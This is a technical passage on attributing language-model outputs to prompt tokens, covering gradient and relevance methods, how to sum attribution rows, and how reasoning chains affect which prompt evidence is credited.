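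The log-probability is the usual quantity to explain, but its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain. If the model gives "est" a probability of 0.999, no change to the prompt can raise it much further, so a plain gradient produces a row of attributions close to zero. The probability has the same problem, but the logit does not level off in this way. When explaining the softmax output, LXT recommends a temperature above 1, which makes the distribution less certain and keeps the gradient from vanishing.

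Another option is to explain why the model wrote token $a$ and not a particular alternative $b$. Nguyen cites Yin and Neubig (2022), who found that such contrastive explanations differ from explanations of $a$ alone and are easier to interpret. The target score is then $z_a - z_b$. This equals $\log p_a - \log p_b$ because the softmax denominator cancels, so logits and log-probabilities give the same score. The analyst has to choose an alternative for every generated token, which is natural for "noir" (perhaps "blanc") but less so for "est".

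Liu and colleagues go beyond the score of a single token. Their Jacobian Scopes start from the final vector $h$, from which the model computes its logits, and choose a direction $w$ in the space of that vector. The score of token $i$ is the length of a gradient:

$$s_i = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} (w \cdot h) \right\rVert_2,$$

with $w$ held constant. It measures how far a small change in the token's embedding can move $h$ along $w$. Each scope uses a different direction:

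- **Semantic Scope** uses the vector $u_y$ of the selected token, so that $w \cdot h$ is its logit.
- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of $h$ itself. A longer $h$ in the same direction makes the distribution more sharply peaked, so this scope measures influence on the model's confidence.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small movement of $h$ changes the whole distribution most.

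Fisher Scope needs this indirect approach because the obvious target has no gradient. A natural measure of change in a distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the new one. It is zero at the real input and cannot be negative, so the real input is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. Liu and colleagues therefore look at the curvature. They compute the matrix

$$F = U^\top \big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - p p^\top\big) U,$$

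where the rows of $U$ are the vectors $u_v$, and use its leading eigenvector as $w$. Once $w$ is known, a single backward pass fills the row.

A translation of Dante by a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters illustrates the method. The row for the English word "world" points to "mondo", its Italian counterpart. For a phrase with no word-for-word translation, the rows spread over several Italian words. These are selected examples, but they show that a transformer's rows can differ clearly from one another, unlike those of the 2019 summariser.

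### What a full table costs

Attributing 300 generated tokens takes 300 backward passes with gradient times input or relevance propagation, and 15,000 forward and backward passes with Integrated Gradients at 50 points. ReAGent is slower still. Zhao and Shan tested it on six models and found that a run took between 108 and 364 rounds on average. At 250 rounds per run and three runs per token, 300 tokens would take 225,000 rounds, each with at least one pass through the model.

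Each row also takes more computation as the text gets longer. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the total computation as proportional to $M \cdot N$, where $M$ is the number of tokens to explain and $N$ is the length of the full text. They give a time of over 10 hours for Integrated Gradients on a 5,000-token response, or about 7 seconds per token. The fastest existing method they timed took more than 38 minutes for 5,000 tokens, on a machine with five A800 graphics processors and 400 GB of total graphics memory. Their own algorithm, FlashTrace, avoids the loop over tokens and took less than 20 seconds.

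Researchers often save time by computing less. Huang and Chan ran Integrated Gradients with only 16 points and limited ReAGent to 32 rounds, far fewer than it needed on average in the original tests. For the perturbation methods, Pan and colleagues removed whole sentences, which typically cut the running time by a factor of 20 to 50 but gave every token in a sentence the same score.

Ferrazzi, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *DECSELFMASK*, used AttnLRP to find the passages in Italian clinical notes that related to a medical topic such as "heart rate". They appended the topic to each note. Every topic had several tokens, but they computed relevance back to the note from only the middle one, which located the relevant words better than the first or the last in a test on annotated medical text. They used a single token because, they say, AttnLRP has to run on one generated token at a time,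 so the computation grows with the length of the output. Separate runs are necessary only if one needs each token's relevance scores separately, rather than their sum or average.

### One backward pass for the total

Many users want a single score for each prompt token over the whole response. With the response fixed, every $f_t$ is a differentiable function of the prompt embeddings. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

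$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_{x_i} f_t = \nabla_{x_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t.$$

The left side takes $T$ backward passes and the right side takes one. The analyst adds the $T$ target scores and runs a single backward pass from the total, which gives the same column sums as the full table, apart from rounding. For gradient times input, the analyst then multiplies the summed gradient by $x_i$, which is the same in every row.

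Integrated Gradients keeps this property if all the rows share the same path:

$$\sum_{t} (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f_t \, d\alpha = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} \sum_{t} f_t \, d\alpha.$$

The rows share a path if the prompt moves from one common baseline and the whole response stays at its real embeddings. They also share a path if the response moves along the line with the prompt, because $f_t$ does not depend on the tokens that follow it. The shortcut fails if different rows use different baselines, or if the prefix moves in some rows and stays fixed in others. The equation also holds for the numerical sums that software uses in place of the integrals, if every row uses the same points.

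Relevance propagation has the property when its rules are linear in the starting relevance. In the basic rule, neuron $k$ passes on its relevance $R_k$ multiplied by fractions that depend only on the activations from the forward pass, which are the same whichever token is being explained. Doubling $R_k$ therefore doubles all the relevance that flows from it. When a neuron receives relevance from several others, the amounts add up without loss, as Achtibat and colleagues note. A single backward pass can thus start from all the chosen logits at once.

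In LXT's code, the relevance of each chosen logit must start at that logit's own value. The quickstart does this for a single logit, but doing the same with the sum of several logits would give every logit the relevance of the whole sum. Starting correctly from all the logits at once would have given Ferrazzi and colleagues the average over all the tokens of a topic, with about as much computation as the middle token alone.

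For a prompt of 500 tokens and a response of 300, the number of passes compares as follows, with 50 points for Integrated Gradients.

| Method | Full table | Total per prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 300 backward | 1 backward |
| Relevance propagation | 300 backward | 1 backward |
| Integrated Gradients | 15,000 forward and backward | 50 forward and backward |
| Removing one token at a time | 799 forward | 500 forward |

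The time of over 10 hours that Pan and colleagues report is thus for explaining 5,000 tokens separately. If each token takes about 7 seconds, explaining the total for the whole response at once should take seconds or tens of seconds. This shortcut does not reduce the memory that each pass needs, however, and Integrated Gradients ran out of memory on most samples in their long-context tests.

A single pass gives only the total, so it doesn't show which part of the response a prompt token affected. Running one pass per sentence is an intermediate option. A summary of 300 tokens in 15 sentences then takes 15 backward passes, and someone checking one doubtful claim needs only the pass for the sentence containing it. The analyst can also weight the tokens differently before adding their scores, for example to leave out punctuation.

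### Operations that break the shortcut

The shortcut fails if the method applies a nonlinear operation, such as taking absolute values, to the individual rows. If a prompt token has a score of 2 in one row and −2 in another, its absolute values add up to 4, but a single backward pass returns 0. Tuckey and colleagues merged their 50 maps by averaging the absolute values, reasoning that a word with negative relevance still influences the output. They also tried averaging the signed values, which one backward pass could have supplied, but absolute values seemed to work better.

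The gradient lengths in Jacobian Scopes cause the same difficulty. Suppose a prompt token's gradients in two rows are (3, 4) and (−3, 4). Each has a length of 5, so the scores add up to 10, but the gradients add up to (0, 8), whose length is 8. The length of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the lengths, so a single pass gives a lower bound on the summed scores. In Grad-ELLM, ReLU sets negative values to zero in each row separately. Scores of 2 and −1 become 2 and 0, which add up to 2, whereas applying ReLU after adding them gives 1.

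The choice of target score can also prevent the rows from adding up to a score for the whole response. Suppose a response has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and removing a prompt word halves both. The token probabilities drop by 0.25 and 0.20, which add up to 0.45, but the probability of the whole response drops by only 0.15, from 0.20 to 0.05. With log-probabilities, each token's score drops by 0.69 and the response's score drops by 1.39, which is the sum apart from rounding. Captum's probability option therefore gives scores for individual tokens that do not add up to the score for the response.

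Normalising each row can change which prompt token has the highest total. In the table for the French translation, the column for "black" adds up to 1.9 and the column for "dog" to 1.5. If each row is first divided by its total, "dog" gets 1.86 and "black" 0.67. The rows for "Le" and "noir" total 0.2 and 3.0, but after normalisation they count equally. "Dog" has the only nonzero score in the row for "Le", so it gets a full point from a word that depended very little on the prompt. ReAGent normalises in a similar way, with a softmax that makes every row sum to 1, and Grad-ELLM also normalises similarly in its last step. The LXT quickstart divides a row by its largest absolute value before plotting it, so anyone who plans to add rows should save the scores before that step.

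## Adding up scores over the prompt and dropping the generated tokens

An attribution table has one row for each generated token, but most questions about a response call for a single list of scores over the prompt. The common way to get one is to choose the rows of interest, add them up and ignore the columns for generated tokens. Walker and Ewetz call this row attribution. If $s_i^{(t)}$ is the score of token $i$ in the row for $y_t$, and $O$ is the set of generated tokens to explain, the score of prompt token $i$ is

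$$a_i = \sum_{t \in O} s_i^{(t)}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, P.$$

The set $O$ can be the whole response, one sentence or one token. Every row in it has the same weight, and the sum leaves out the scores of generated tokens.

According to Walker and Ewetz, the practice started with perturbation methods, and researchers later applied it to gradients, Integrated Gradients and attention weights. Much of the later work improved the base attribution, for example by finding better replacements for removed tokens, but did not change how the scores were added up.

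### Why people add the rows

If each row explains the log-probability of one token, adding the rows attributes the log-probability of the whole response, because log-probabilities add up over its tokens. Adding rows that explain logits gives a sum of logits, which does not correspond to the probability of anything. The summed scores measure how strongly each prompt token supports this exact text. A paraphrase with the same meaning would have its own log-probability and its own scores.

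The list also has $P$ entries however long the response is, so one can compare two responses to the same prompt token by token. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* uses this to check whether a model's explanation of an answer depends on the same parts of the question as the answer. The model answers a multiple-choice question and then writes five explanations of up to 400 tokens each. The paper attributes the log-probability of the answer and of each explanation to the question's tokens, leaving out punctuation and formatting. It then compares the lists by rank correlation and cosine similarity. Neither measure changes if all the scores in one list double, which matters because a long explanation has many more rows to add than a short answer.

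On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the rank correlation for LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 0.18 when LIME supplied the scores, with 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.32 for the best. With Integrated Gradients the average was 0.42, and even the worst explanation reached 0.34. The choice of base attribution made more difference than the choice of explanation, so lists are comparable across responses only if the same method produced them. When models were fine-tuned to write explanations that matched their answers more closely, the improvement carried over to other sets of questions but not from one attribution method to the other.

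Captum returns the same kind of list. In the Captum tutorial *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, the prompt describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and stops where his personal interests should follow. The response to explain is "playing guitar, hiking, and spending time with his family." Captum returns 18 scores for the whole response, one per prompt token, and a table with a row for each of the 15 response tokens but columns only for the 18 prompt tokens.

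Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add up rows of a more elaborate kind. For a span of generated tokens, their score is

$$a_i = \sum_{t \in O} M_t[i] \left( \beta S_i^{(t)} + \gamma I_i^{(t)} \right).$$

$M_t[i]$ is token $i$'s share of the attention-based flow of information into the prediction of $y_t$. $S_i^{(t)}$ measures how sharply the log-probability of $y_t$ curves as the embedding of token $i$ changes. $I_i^{(t)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without token $i$. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5 in the main experiments.

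Pramanik and colleagues name the joint log-probability of the span as their target, but these scores do not split a change in it among the tokens. None of the three quantities can be negative, so even a prompt token that makes the response less likely gets a positive score. The shares $M_t[i]$ also add up to 1 over all the tokens before $y_t$, including generated ones. When the generated tokens take a large share, the scores of the prompt tokens shrink, and the formula does not correct for this when it adds the rows.

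### A worked table

In this example, the prompt has two tokens, p1 and p2, and the response has three, g1, g2 and g3. The scores are invented, and each row adds up to 1.

| Token explained | p1 | p2 | g1 | g2 | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | | | 0 |
| g2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | | 0.70 |
| g3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Sum over the prompt columns | 1.05 | 0.45 | | | |

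For the whole response, p1 leads by 1.05 to 0.45, but for g3 alone, p2 leads by 0.15 to 0.05. The lead of p1 comes entirely from the first row, g1. Without that row, p2 leads by 0.35 to 0.15. If g1 is a routine opening word and g3 is the fact that someone wants to check, the total for the whole response ranks the wrong prompt token first, and the analyst should put only g3 in $O$.

The formula gives the three rows equal weight, but g1 contributes five times as much to the result as g3, because the prompt columns add up to 1.0 in the first row, 0.3 in the second and 0.2 in the third. Row attribution drops the other 1.5 of the 3 units in the table. The main criticism of the method is that some of those dropped units reflect influence that began in the prompt and passed through g1 and g2.

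### Deleting the columns or holding the prefix fixed

An analyst can keep generated tokens out of the result in two ways. One is to score all the preceding tokens and then delete the scores for the generated ones. The other is to leave the generated prefix unchanged and vary only the prompt, so that the prefix never receives a score.

Some base attributions give the same prompt scores whether the prefix is held fixed or varied along with the prompt. Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the real input, where the prefix has its real value. Removing one prompt token at a time also leaves the prefix intact. Relevance propagation has no baseline to set, and relevance always flows back to the prefix as well as the prompt, so the analyst has to delete the prefix's columns. The choice matters for Integrated Gradients and for methods that perturb several tokens at once, because the state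 of the prefix then affects the prompt scores.

Two small functions show how. Let $x_1$ stand for the prompt and $x_2$ for the generated prefix, both equal to 1, with a baseline of 0. In the first function, the next token requires both, so $f = x_1 x_2$, which is the function used earlier to compare baselines. Deleting the prefix's column leaves the prompt with a score of 1/2, whereas holding the prefix at 1 gives the prompt a score of 1.

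If either input is enough by itself, as in $f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, moving both inputs from 0 to 1 again gives each a score of one half. With the prefix held at 1, however, $f$ equals 1 whatever the prompt is, so the prompt's score is 0. Holding the prefix fixed therefore measures what the prompt adds once the prefix is there. Scoring both inputs and then deleting the prefix's columns splits their joint effects between them and discards the prefix's share.

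The two procedures also differ in completeness. With the prefix held fixed and log-probabilities as target scores, a complete method satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{P} a_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x', y_{<t}) \big] = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x'),$$

where $x'$ is the baseline prompt and $y$ the whole response. Anyone can check this total by scoring the same response under both prompts. As Nguyen points out for a single token, the scores then add up to the prompt's contribution given the prefix and not to everything that drove the prediction.

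If the prefix varies along with the prompt, completeness holds only when the table includes the prefix's columns. Without them, the remaining scores generally don't add up to the difference between any two runs of the model. In the example with $f = x_1 x_2$, the prompt's score is one half, but restoring the prompt changes $f$ by 1 if the prefix is present and by 0 if it is absent.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on the version with a fixed prefix. The method scores the stored response twice, once after the real prompt and once after a copy with an end-of-sequence token in place of each prompt token under study. For each operation in the network, it computes a secant slope, the change in the operation's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. It passes these slopes backwards through the network in place of derivatives. Multiplying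 the slopes that reach each embedding by the change in that embedding gives scores that add up to the measured change in log-probability. Generated tokens have the same embeddings in both runs, so their scores are exactly zero.

DeltaTrace's scores are signed and share one unit, so a user can add them over a sentence or passage of the prompt. But completeness fixes only their total, and each score still depends on the reference prompt and on the rules for splitting joint effects, such as the equal split that Liang and colleagues use when two factors of a product change together.

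### How much the choice changes the ranking

In Nguyen's test of Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, the generated tokens received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt 10% and formatting tokens 36%. Deleting the generated columns removes the 29%, but roughly half of the remainder falls on formatting tokens and only about 35% on the question. Row attribution alone therefore does not isolate the words the user wrote, which is a good reason to leave out formatting tokens too, as *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* does.

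Nguyen then repeated the attribution with the prefix held fixed and compared the two rankings of the prompt tokens. Their rank correlation was 0.63 and their top-five overlap was 0.56, so on average they shared fewer than three of their top five tokens. Both rankings cover only the prompt, so the difference comes from the values that the prefix took along the path of integration, not from the missing columns.

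The change is about as large as the one caused by using the log-probability instead of the logit as the target score. Some of it may be numerical error, and the shares could differ considerably for longer responses. Still, the result is reason enough to state which procedure produced a set of prompt scores.

Leaving the generated columns in can mislead people in another way. Nguyen describes someone who finds a false statement in a summary and computes its attribution over all the preceding text. Most of the attribution falls on the summary's earlier words and little on the source document, so the person concludes that the document played no part. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The scores correctly show which tokens helped predict the next one, but the person wanted to know which parts of the document led to the false statement. To find those parts, Nguyen recommends holding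 the summary fixed up to the false passage and attributing the passage to the document alone.

Captum's code combines the two procedures. Its gradient class attaches the same response tokens to every version of the prompt, including the baseline. When Captum runs Integrated Gradients on the embeddings, those tokens are therefore identical at both ends of the path and get a score of zero. The gradient class then removes their columns and adds the rows together. Removing the columns matters more for Captum's version of gradient times input, where they contain nonzero scores, but it doesn't change the prompt scores. For perturbation methods, Captum alters only the prompt and attaches the stored response to each altered copy.

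If the user does not supply a baseline, this code has Captum set the token numbers of the prompt to 0. Each prompt token then starts from the embedding of whichever token has number 0 in the vocabulary, instead of the usual vector of zeros. The scores add up to the change in log-probability relative to a prompt made only of that token, which may be an odd text for the model to continue.

### Averaging, normalising and dropping signs

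Many implementations change the rows or their sum before reporting a result. The mildest change is averaging, which divides the sum by the number of rows. In the worked table, this gives 0.35 for p1 and 0.15 for p2, in the same order as before. The scores from a complete method now add up to the average change in log-probability per generated token.

Averaging the scores makes responses of different lengths easier to compare, but it dilutes local effects. Suppose a prompt token has a score of 2 for one generated token and 0 for all the others. Its average is 0.2 in a response of 10 tokens and 0.02 in a response of 100, although its effect on that one token is the same.

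Normalising each row can change which prompt token leads, as it did in the French example, and the outcome also depends on which columns the analyst includes. The rows of the worked table already add up to 1 over all preceding tokens. If the analyst drops the generated columns first and then rescales what is left, the result is different:

| Token explained | p1 | p2 |
|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
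| g2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| g3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Sum | 1.48 | 1.52 |

p2 now has the highest score, by a small margin, because g2 and g3 count as much as g1. This may be what the analyst wants if every word of the response matters equally. But the scores are no longer in units of log-probability, and they no longer satisfy completeness because they always add up to the number of rows, regardless of the prompt's effect.

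Rescaling signed rows can also produce very large values. Two prompt scores of 1.0 and −0.9 add up to 0.1, and dividing by that total turns them into 10 and −9. It is safer to add the rows first and then rescale the final list. This keeps the ranking and the proportions as long as the total is positive, and anyone who records the total can recover the original scores.

Dropping the signs changes what the sum measures, and an example in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much. The paper tests how five details in the prompt about Dave affected three interests in a response about golf, hiking and cooking. It uses Shapley Value Sampling, which adds the details to a reference prompt in random orders and averages the effect of each. The last two columns below add up each detail's scores over the three interests, with and without signs.

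| Detail | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 | 1.18 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 2.23 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 | 1.32 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 | 0.54 |

By signed sum, "lawyer" is the only detail that supports the three interests taken together. "Palm Coast" has almost no net effect, because it makes golf much more likely and hiking less likely, and the two effects nearly cancel. By absolute values, "Palm Coast" ranks first and "lawyer" fourth. The signed sums are useful for finding what made this combination of interests likely, and the absolute values for finding which details made a difference anywhere in the response, though reading the rows is better for that.

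The signed sums add up to 0.07, which is the combined effect of all five details on the three interests. The absolute values add up to 6.26, which does not correspond to any change in the model's output. Keeping only positive scores also breaks completeness, and the result depends on whether the analyst removes negative scores before or after adding the rows, as with Grad-ELLM. "Palm Coast" gets 1.08 if the analyst removes them before and 0 if the analyst removes them after. DeltaTrace produces signed scores, but Liang and colleagues set negative final scores to zero when they rank prompt tokens to find the evidence for an answer.

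### Measuring the prefix's share

The generated columns that row attribution drops contain information about how much each prediction depended on the text so far. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) studied these columns in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*. They applied a form of relevance propagation to transformers that translated English into French, with the English sentence as the source and the French words before the current position as the prefix. At each step, they explained the model's highest logit and rescaled the scores so that the source and prefix scores summed to 1. They averaged the results over 1,000 sentence pairs with the same lengths, for instance 20 English and 23 French tokens.

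The source's share starts at 1, because there is no prefix yet, and falls as the translation gets longer. In the worked table, the prompt's share also falls from row to row, from 1.0 to 0.3 to 0.2. Voita and colleagues suggest that a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to use next, and that the model has to do more to keep the sentence fluent. The source's share drops sharply at the last step, when the model predicts the end marker.

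Voita and colleagues also replaced the prefix with other text. The source had a larger share when the prefix was the model's own translation than when it was a human one, perhaps because the model writes simpler sentences. When the prefix came from an unrelated French sentence, the source's share fell at every position, even if the prefix was only one token. They link this to hallucination in translation, where a model writes fluent text that has little to do with the source.

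One suspected cause is exposure bias. In standard training the model sees only correct prefixes, but in use it continues its own, which may contain errors. To test this, Voita and colleagues compared several training methods. After unrelated prefixes, the source's share was largest with minimum risk training, which scores whole translations that the model produces itself. Replacing 10% of the French tokens with random ones during training also raised the source's share, whereas doing the same to the English tokens lowered it. Models also relied more on the source as the training data grew from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs.

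Voita and colleagues did add up rows when they wanted to know which positions in the English sentence mattered most for the whole translation. The early rows would have dominated a plain sum, so they first divided each source score by the source's total share at that step, the same rescaling that put p2 ahead in the worked table. The marker at the end of the English sentence scored well above the other tokens. Apart from the last three tokens, earlier positions mattered more than later ones.

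These shares depend on the rule for passing relevance backwards. Voita and colleagues used a rule that counts only positive contributions, after a version that also used negative ones gave patterns they found unreasonable. The shares therefore describe only supporting evidence and are not comparable with Nguyen's 29%, which includes negative scores at their absolute size. A large share for the prefix also does not show that the source was unimportant, because the model normally writes the prefix from the source. The test with unrelated prefixes avoids this ambiguity because those French words did not come from the English sentence, so the source could not have influenced the prediction through them.

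## What is missed when generated tokens are dropped

Walker and Ewetz argue that row attribution gives incomplete and misleading prompt scores because it ignores the prompt's influence through earlier generated tokens. Whether they are right depends on which part of the response the analyst wants to explain.

### The argument against row attribution

Walker and Ewetz start from the dependence between generated tokens. This dependence matters most when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought reasoning), because the answer uses results that appear only in the intermediate steps.

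They add that a base attribution captures only direct effects. If the prompt determined a reasoning step and the step determined the answer, the answer's row has a high score for the step and a low or zero score for the prompt. Row attribution then deletes the step's column, which removes the only sign in that row of the prompt's indirect effect through the step.

Their last complaint is that row attribution sums the selected rows with equal weight, as if all the generated tokens contributed equally to what the analyst wants to explain.

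A simple sum illustrates all of this. The prompt says that Ann has 7 blue pens and buys 5 more, and asks how many she has. The model writes "The pens are blue. The total is 12. Answer: 12." Assume that it works out the first 12 from the numbers in the prompt and copies the second 12 from the first. With invented scores, and leaving out all other tokens, the attribution table is:

| Token explained | blue | 7 | 5 | first 12 |
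|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 3 | 0 | 0 | |
| first 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| second 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Selecting only the answer's row gives every prompt token a score of zero, even though the model would have written 13 both times if the prompt had said 8 pens instead of 7. Selecting all three rows gives 7 and 5 a score of 1 each, but "blue" scores highest, with 3, because a remark that the answer doesn't use counts as much as the step it does use. Ranking 7 and 5 highest would require weighting the row for the first 12 by how much the answer depends on it, which is the idea behind CAGE, Walker and Ewetz's method.

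In these models, generated tokens depend on earlier ones, and base attributions measure direct effects, but these facts don't imply that the sum of the rows leaves something out. The prompt's direct effect on the first 12 is also the first part of its indirect effect on the second 12, and it is still in the table if the analyst selects that row. The argument also doesn't apply to a single-token response, which has no earlier generated token to trace through.

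### Examples from reasoning tasks

Walker and Ewetz give an example much like the pens. They inserted meaningless sentences between the real ones in an arithmetic word problem and explained only the last sentence of the response, which stated the answer. They scored the prompt sentences by perturbation. Row attribution missed two of the sentences needed to solve the problem, while CAGE credited all of them.

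In another example from Walker and Ewetz, the model has to list three of five facts and chooses the second, third and fifth. The analyst explains only the last two items on the list. Both methods mainly credit the two facts that these items repeat, but CAGE also credits the second fact, which the model had already listed. Walker and Ewetz think this reflects how the model avoids repeating itself, which is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the second fact and letting the model write a new list.

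Pan and colleagues tried to measure the problem with a task from RULER, a benchmark for long inputs. In this task, variable assignments are scattered through irrelevant text. One variable gets a value, a second copies the first, and so on, and the model has to follow the chain. Qwen3-8B did the task once with a direct answer and once with written-out reasoning, and was correct both times. Pan and colleagues then attributed the tokens of the final answer to all the text before them.

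The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the attribution, rising to over 90% as the reasoning got longer. Pan and colleagues also computed a recovery rate, the share of the known key tokens in the prompt that rank among the top 10% of prompt tokens. It fell from 26% for the direct answer to below 10% with reasoning. A random ranking would recover about 10% on average, so with reasoning the scores located the evidence no better than chance.

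The recovery rate is the more important result for row attribution. If the reasoning receives 90% of the attribution, the prompt tokens' scores shrink, but they could shrink in proportion and keep their order. The recovery rate ranks only prompt tokens, so it depends only on that order. The rate fell, so deleting the generated columns and rescaling the rest would not have brought the key tokens back to the top.

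The diagnostic uses only one example from the benchmark, so the recovery percentages show what can happen, but not how often it happens or how large the effect usually is. It is also unclear which method produced them. The main text says that Pan and colleagues used AttnLRP, but their appendix says that the baseline in this comparison was perturbation.

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism for models that take images as well as text. In its example, the relevant part of a picture is an officer's cap, and the model's reasoning mentions the cap's features in words such as "wearing" and "badge" before it answers. Attributing the answer directly to the image ranks the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following only the strongest path through the reasoning raises it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raises it to 2nd. Yuan and colleagues chose this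 example to motivate their own method, but it shows how far a direct score can underrate evidence that the model has already put into words.

### The whole response: nothing is missing

In all but one of these examples, the analyst explained only the answer. The result is different when the target is the whole response. Write $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer. The log-probability of the reasoning and answer together is a sum over their tokens, so its gradient with respect to the embedding of prompt token $i$ is

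$$\nabla_{x_i} \log p(z, y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \nabla_{x_i} \log p(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}) + \sum_{t} \nabla_{x_i} \log p(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t}).$$

Every term on the right is a direct effect with the generated prefix held fixed. There are no indirect terms, because the formula gives the probability of one particular text, whose tokens do not change when the prompt does. Each token's log-probability enters the total once, so adding up all the rows with equal weights gives this gradient exactly.

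In the pens example, suppose each score is the drop in log-probability when a prompt token is removed. Removing "7" lowers the log-probability of the first 12 by 1. It does not affect the second 12, because the first 12 is still there to copy. The log-probability of the whole response therefore falls by 1, which is the score row attribution gives to "7". Giving "7" any further credit for the second 12 would make its score larger than the change it is supposed to explain.

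The same holds for Integrated Gradients with a shared baseline prompt and a fixed response, but not for rows that the analyst has normalised or converted to absolute values.

Under these conditions, the criticism is wrong if the goal is to explain the probability of the whole response. "Blue" has the largest effect on that probability, because a model that had not read the word would be unlikely to write it. But most people who ask why a model answered 12 don't want to know about the colour.

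### The answer alone: a term is missing

To explain the answer without its reasoning, one needs the probability that the model gives this answer by any route. That is an average over all the reasoning it might write:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x) \, p(y \mid x, z).$$

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, use the logarithm of this quantity to train models from questions and correct answers when nobody has written down the reasoning. To find its gradient, differentiate each product in the sum, using the fact that the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Then divide by $p(y \mid x)$:

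$$\nabla_{x_i} \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x, y) \Big[ \nabla_{x_i} \log p(z \mid x) + \nabla_{x_i} \log p(y \mid x, z) \Big].$$

The weight $p(z \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the model wrote reasoning $z$, given the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$. Inside the brackets, the first term is the effect of the prompt on the reasoning, and the second is its direct effect on the answer. An analyst who selects only the answer's rows computes the second term for one piece of reasoning and drops the first, so Walker and Ewetz are right that something is missing for this target.

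Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, derive the same two parts for the probability instead of its logarithm. Row attribution would drop the part they call the "reasoning term". They differentiate with respect to the model's weights, but the algebra is the same for prompt embeddings. Phan and colleagues come closer to attribution because they train embedding vectors placed in front of the prompt and keep the model's weights fixed.

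The missing term can be the prompt's entire effect on the answer. Phan and colleagues mostly study tasks in which the reasoning determines the answer. For example, they count the answer as "(a)" if the text ends with "The answer is (a)". The probability of the answer given the reasoning is then either 0 or 1 and does not depend on the prompt, so the direct term is zero and the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning.

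In the earlier scalar example, the prompt is a number $x$, and at $x = 0.6$ the model writes A with probability 0.73 and B with probability 0.27. Suppose A and B are reasoning steps, and the final answer is "yes" with probability 0.9 after A and 0.2 after B, whatever $x$ is. Suppose also that the model wrote A and then "yes".

| Log-probability explained | Slope at $x = 0.6$ |
|---|---|
| "yes", given that the model wrote A | 0 |
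| A and "yes" together | 2.69 |
| "yes", averaged over A and B | 1.93 |

The answer's row gives $x$ a score of zero, even though raising $x$ makes "yes" more likely by making A more likely. Adding the row for A gives 2.69, which overstates the effect of $x$ on "yes" alone, because the model could also have reached "yes" through B.

The slope for the answer alone, 1.93, is a weighted average of the combined slopes for the two responses that end in "yes". The combined slope is 2.69 when the model writes A first and would have been −7.31 if it had written B. The weights are about 92% and 8%, the shares of "yes" responses that contain A and B. In general, the gradient for the answer alone is the average of the whole-response gradients over all the reasoning that leads to that answer. When the model samples from its full softmax, the reasoning the analyst sees is one random draw from those possibilities.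 Adding all the rows therefore gives an estimate of the answer's gradient that is correct on average, but adding only the answer's rows generally does not.

However, a single draw can be far off. Suppose "yes" had a probability of 0.9 after either step. The reasoning would then be irrelevant, and the true slope for "yes" would be zero, but the whole-response slope would still be 2.69 after A. "Blue" leads in the pens example for the same reason, since it gets credit for a remark that makes no difference to the answer.

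Such credit cancels out over many samples. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a short proof that the gradient of $\log p(z \mid x)$ averages to zero over the model's own reasoning, because the probabilities of all possible reasoning always add up to 1. The missing term can therefore be written as

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)} \left[ \left( \frac{p(y \mid x, z)}{p(y \mid x)} - 1 \right) \nabla_{x_i} \log p(z \mid x) \right].$$

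The factor in round brackets is positive for reasoning that makes the answer more likely than usual, negative for reasoning that makes it less likely, and zero for reasoning that makes no difference. Walker and Ewetz object that row attribution weights all rows equally, and this factor is the correct weight for attributing the answer's probability. But it applies to a whole piece of reasoning, so it does not show which step within one response mattered.

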